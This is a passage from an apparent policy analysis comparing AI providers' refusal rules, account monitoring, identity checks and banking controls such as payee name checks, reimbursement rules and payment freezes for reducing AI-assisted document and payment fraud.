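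A ban's benefit could disappear if the staff or software checking for forgeries became slightly less careful. For example, a bank might receive 100 forged passport photos a month, ten of them made with AI, and accept 30. If a ban removed all ten and nobody switched tools, the bank would receive 90. It would still accept 30 if it let through a third of the forgeries instead of 30%.

It isn't clear how often a narrow rule gives recipients false assurance. A provider can reduce the risk by announcing that it refuses only certain documents and that recipients should keep checking every document. A broader rule could create even more false assurance, since claiming to block fraud promises more than claiming to block forged passports.

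### Four rules for a million requests

We can use the invented population to compare the narrow rule with three broader ones. One of these bars branded invoices only when there is evidence against the requester, such as a request to replace the bank details on another firm's invoice. We assume this evidence is present in 60% of the fraudulent invoice requests and 2% of the honest ones.

| What the provider refuses | Fraudulent requests refused | Share of all fraudulent requests | Honest requests refused |
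|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passports | 600 | 23% | 400 |
| Passports and all branded invoices | 1,600 | 62% | 19,400 |
| Passports, and branded invoices with adverse requester evidence | 1,200 | 47% | 780 |
| Everything | 2,579 | 100% | 997,421 |

Compared with refusing only passports, using evidence about the requester doubles the number of fraudulent requests the provider refuses, but it also turns away 380 more honest users. Refusing every invoice would catch another 400 fraudulent requests but turn away another 18,620 honest users.

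These figures count refusals, so the next table accounts for the prevented share, *u*. As before, a fraud does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Each figure is the harm the rule prevents minus the harm it does to honest users, measured in wrongful refusals. The last column assumes that passports are hard to replace and letters are easy.

| What the provider refuses | *u* is 0.2 for everything | *u* is 0.1 for everything | *u* is 0.5 for passports, 0.1 for invoices and 0.01 for letters |
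|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passports | 11,600 | 5,600 | 29,600 |
| Passports and all branded invoices | 12,600 | −3,400 | 20,600 |
| Passports, and branded invoices with adverse requester evidence | 23,220 | 11,220 | 35,220 |
| Everything | −945,841 | −971,631 | −956,442 |

The rule that uses requester evidence does best in all three columns. Adding suspicious invoices to the passport rule is worthwhile if refusing them prevents more than about 0.6% of the harm from the frauds among them. For the remaining invoices, the threshold is about 47%.

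The result depends on how good the evidence about the requester is, and fraudsters may learn to avoid giving any. If only 10% of fraudulent invoice requests still contained such evidence, the provider would refuse 100 of them instead of 600. The rule would then stop 27% of all fraudulent requests, barely more than the passport rule. Refusing those invoice requests would still be worthwhile if it prevented more than 3.8% of the harm.

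None of these rules prevents much of the total harm at the lower values of *u*. If *u* is 0.2, even the best one prevents about 9% of the harm from all 2,579 frauds. Preventing much more requires controls that don't depend on the content of an invoice or a letter.

### Controls on accounts and users

#### Patterns across an account

A provider can look at what an account does over time instead of judging one message. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* says that the accounts behind "Date Bait", the Indonesian dating scam, also translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers. A translated instruction to a worker looks like ordinary office business unless the same account also produces reports on how much each target will pay.

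OpenAI closed accounts on this kind of evidence, which shows that the method can find scams that filters for individual messages would miss. The closures don't show how many scams the method misses or how quickly the scammers opened new accounts.

Looking for patterns of fraud reduces privacy because the provider has to keep and compare conversations, including honest people's letters about debts, illnesses and divorces. Deleting conversations after a few days would protect these people, but it would also make a romance scam that lasts for weeks harder to detect. Some honest accounts will also look suspicious, and an automatic ban could cut off victims who paste in a scammer's messages to ask for help. Having staff review accounts first would prevent some of these mistakes, but the staff would have to read private conversations.

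#### Limits on bulk sending

The FBI says investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its recipient. A provider could therefore limit how many personalised messages a new account can produce in a day, or ask for more information above a certain number. It wouldn't need to read the messages for signs of intent.

Schools, charities and shops also write to thousands of people, so a low limit on how many messages a user can request would inconvenience them. Scammers can get around it by using several accounts, or by asking for one template and inserting the names themselves. Email, phone and social media companies are better placed to set limits, because they can see how many strangers an account contacts and how many recipients complain.

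Volume limits would do almost nothing about business email compromise, because a criminal may need to send only one convincing email and the average complaint involved a loss of $123,000.

#### Identity checks on users

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they were. A spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) said this applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes somewhat wider uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine checks.

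Users need a physical identity document with a photo, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. Verifying the organisation could help with branded invoices, because a verified link to the courier company is good evidence that the user is allowed to issue its paperwork.

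An identity check is much less informative about someone who wants a payment reminder. A fraudster can have a genuine passport, and managers of a scam compound could force trafficked workers to verify accounts with their own passports. The check may be more useful after a ban, when a scammer would need another person's document and face to open a new account. It is vulnerable to the same attacks as a bank's check, including forged cards and injected video. Anthropic gives no figures on how much fraud its checks have prevented.

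The checks require people to hand over sensitive information. The verification company Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also says it doesn't train models on the data but may have to disclose it in response to valid legal process. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona also collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. People can't change their faces if this data is stolen, as they could a password. Some people also have no current photo ID, or have good reasons to remain anonymous. Users have complained about the checks, with one writing "We are living in 1984," according to Business Today.

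The burden on honest users depends heavily on how many people a provider checks. Suppose a check burdens an honest user a twentieth as much as a refusal. In the invented population, checking everyone who asks for ordinary correspondence would be worthwhile only if it prevented about half of the harm from the 979 frauds. If the provider instead checked only accounts with suspicious patterns, which cover 40% of those frauds and 0.5% of the honest requests, the checks would have to prevent only about 0.6% of the harm from the frauds they covered.

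### Controls outside AI

#### Matching a name to an account

When someone makes a bank transfer, their bank can check whether the account belongs to the person or company they think they are paying. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank sends the name and account details to the payee's bank. The result can be a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check isn't possible.

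This check could have helped Tom, because neither an accomplice's account nor Helen's own would match the joinery firm's name. It wouldn't detect a charge for work the firm never did, because the payment would go to the firm's own account and the names would match. A criminal could also get around it by opening an account in a similar company name, or by inventing a reason for the mismatch.

The evidence that these checks reduce fraud is weak. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports more than 2 million checks a day in Britain and calls the service a success, but doesn't estimate how much fraud it prevented. The regulator's earlier *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) was more cautious and found "some evidence" that the checks had slowed the growth of some scams.

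Banks throughout the euro area have had to offer the check since October 2025. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million checks in the first five months. In a survey of people in Latvia, 68% had noticed the new checks, and half of those said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers, though these can result from typing mistakes as well as fraud.

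Eftsure's *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* reports a less positive view from Erwin Kulk, an executive at EBA Clearing, which operates payment systems for European banks. He said the company's figures showed no significant reduction in fraud. Eftsure sells additional checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Fraud could also have been higher without the name checks.

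Name checks have drawbacks even when they are free to the payer. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* says that shortened names and aliases can produce false mismatches, and that customers who see too many may start to ignore the warnings. The checks also reduce privacy slightly, because a payer who gets a close match sees the account holder's name.

#### Making banks share the loss

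Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies each pay half, so the receiving company has a reason to look for customers who collect stolen money, whatever the criminal wrote to the victim.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that the value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The largest falls were at companies that previously had the highest fraud rates. This suggests the policy contributed, but it affected the whole market at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

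The apparent improvement is partly due to how Frontier counted cases. Frontier used the date of each scam, while UK Finance, which counts cases when companies close them, reported an increase in 2025. Investment scams can take a long time to come to light, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the policy did. Frontier can't yet say how the policy affected long-running scams.

Payment companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But international scams, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. If the policy caused all of that increase, then about 53% of the £73 million moved abroad and about 47% was prevented. After including this increase and an estimated £18 million for scams that victims haven't yet reported, Frontier estimates a result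 between a net loss of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. It believes the true result is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the policy.

The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In the FBI's data, complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54% of all reported losses, so a control on bank transfers can miss a large share of losses.

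#### Stopping money after it leaves

The FBI can ask banks to freeze stolen money if victims report the fraud quickly. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 incidents, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion criminals had tried to steal. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of all reported losses, and freezing money doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back.

In the Missouri case, one report helped protect someone else. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account after receiving false instructions. The receiving bank recognised the problem and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment, and neither bank had to judge whether the email looked genuine.

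For investment scams, the FBI also uses complaints to find people who are still paying. It warned 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them hadn't known they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, though that depends on how much they would have sent otherwise. The method requires investigators to examine people's financial dealings before those people ask for help.

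#### Asking the issuer

A landlord can ask an employer whether it issued a payslip, and a bank can ask a state authority about a licence if the authority offers that service. Checking with the issuer exposes even a perfect forgery, but not a genuine document issued on false information, such as the identity card Thomas Seitz got with a false birth certificate.

The person checking has to find the issuer's contact details independently, because a forged payslip can include the forger's phone number. Calls also take time, and an applicant may not want their employer to know they are looking for a new flat. The person checking would reveal less by giving the issuer only a document number and asking for a yes or no.

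Workplace pressure can make it difficult for employees to call and verify a payment request. In an Eftsure survey, only 25% of Australian employees felt comfortable questioning a suspicious payment request from a senior executive, and 32% felt pressure to process payments quickly. A company that requires a call for every change of bank details removes some of that pressure, because employees can make the call without implying that they suspect their boss.

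### Different rules along the range

A provider can combine these approaches instead of using one rule for every artifact:

| Request | What the provider does | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic passport for Daniel Marsh | Refuses on content alone, with exceptions for verified organisations | Banks keep checking the document and the face |
| A courier company's invoice | Answers by default, but refuses or offers dummy bank details if there is adverse evidence about the requester | The customer confirms the account with the courier |
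| A friendly payment reminder | Writes it, and acts only on a stated purpose or a suspicious pattern across the account | Banks check the payee's name and look for accounts that collect stolen money |

The combination keeps most of the narrow rule's advantages for documents like passports. It also uses evidence about invoices that the narrow rule would ignore, and it doesn't require a model to find intent in a polite email.

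Judging each request by its context is less predictable than applying a fixed rule, because two people could ask for the same invoice and get different answers. The one who is refused may want to know why. If the provider explains that it refused because of the request to change the bank details, an honest user can supply more information, but a fraudster learns to make that change in another program. Offering dummy bank details before refusing would soften the effect on honest users such as freelance designers.

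The combined approach also leaves banks with much of the cost. Some of the people Frontier interviewed made a similar complaint about the reimbursement rule, which puts most of the burden on payment companies even though many scams start on online platforms or by phone. An AI provider saves money by leaving banks to deal with the emails, and it doesn't bear the losses if they fail to stop the fraud.

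One partial answer is for AI providers to investigate when a bank or platform reports a fraud. If a forged passport still carries a watermark, the bank would usually need to send only the image for the provider to look for the account responsible. To trace an email, the bank might have to hand over a customer's private correspondence, and the provider would have to search its users' conversations for matching text.
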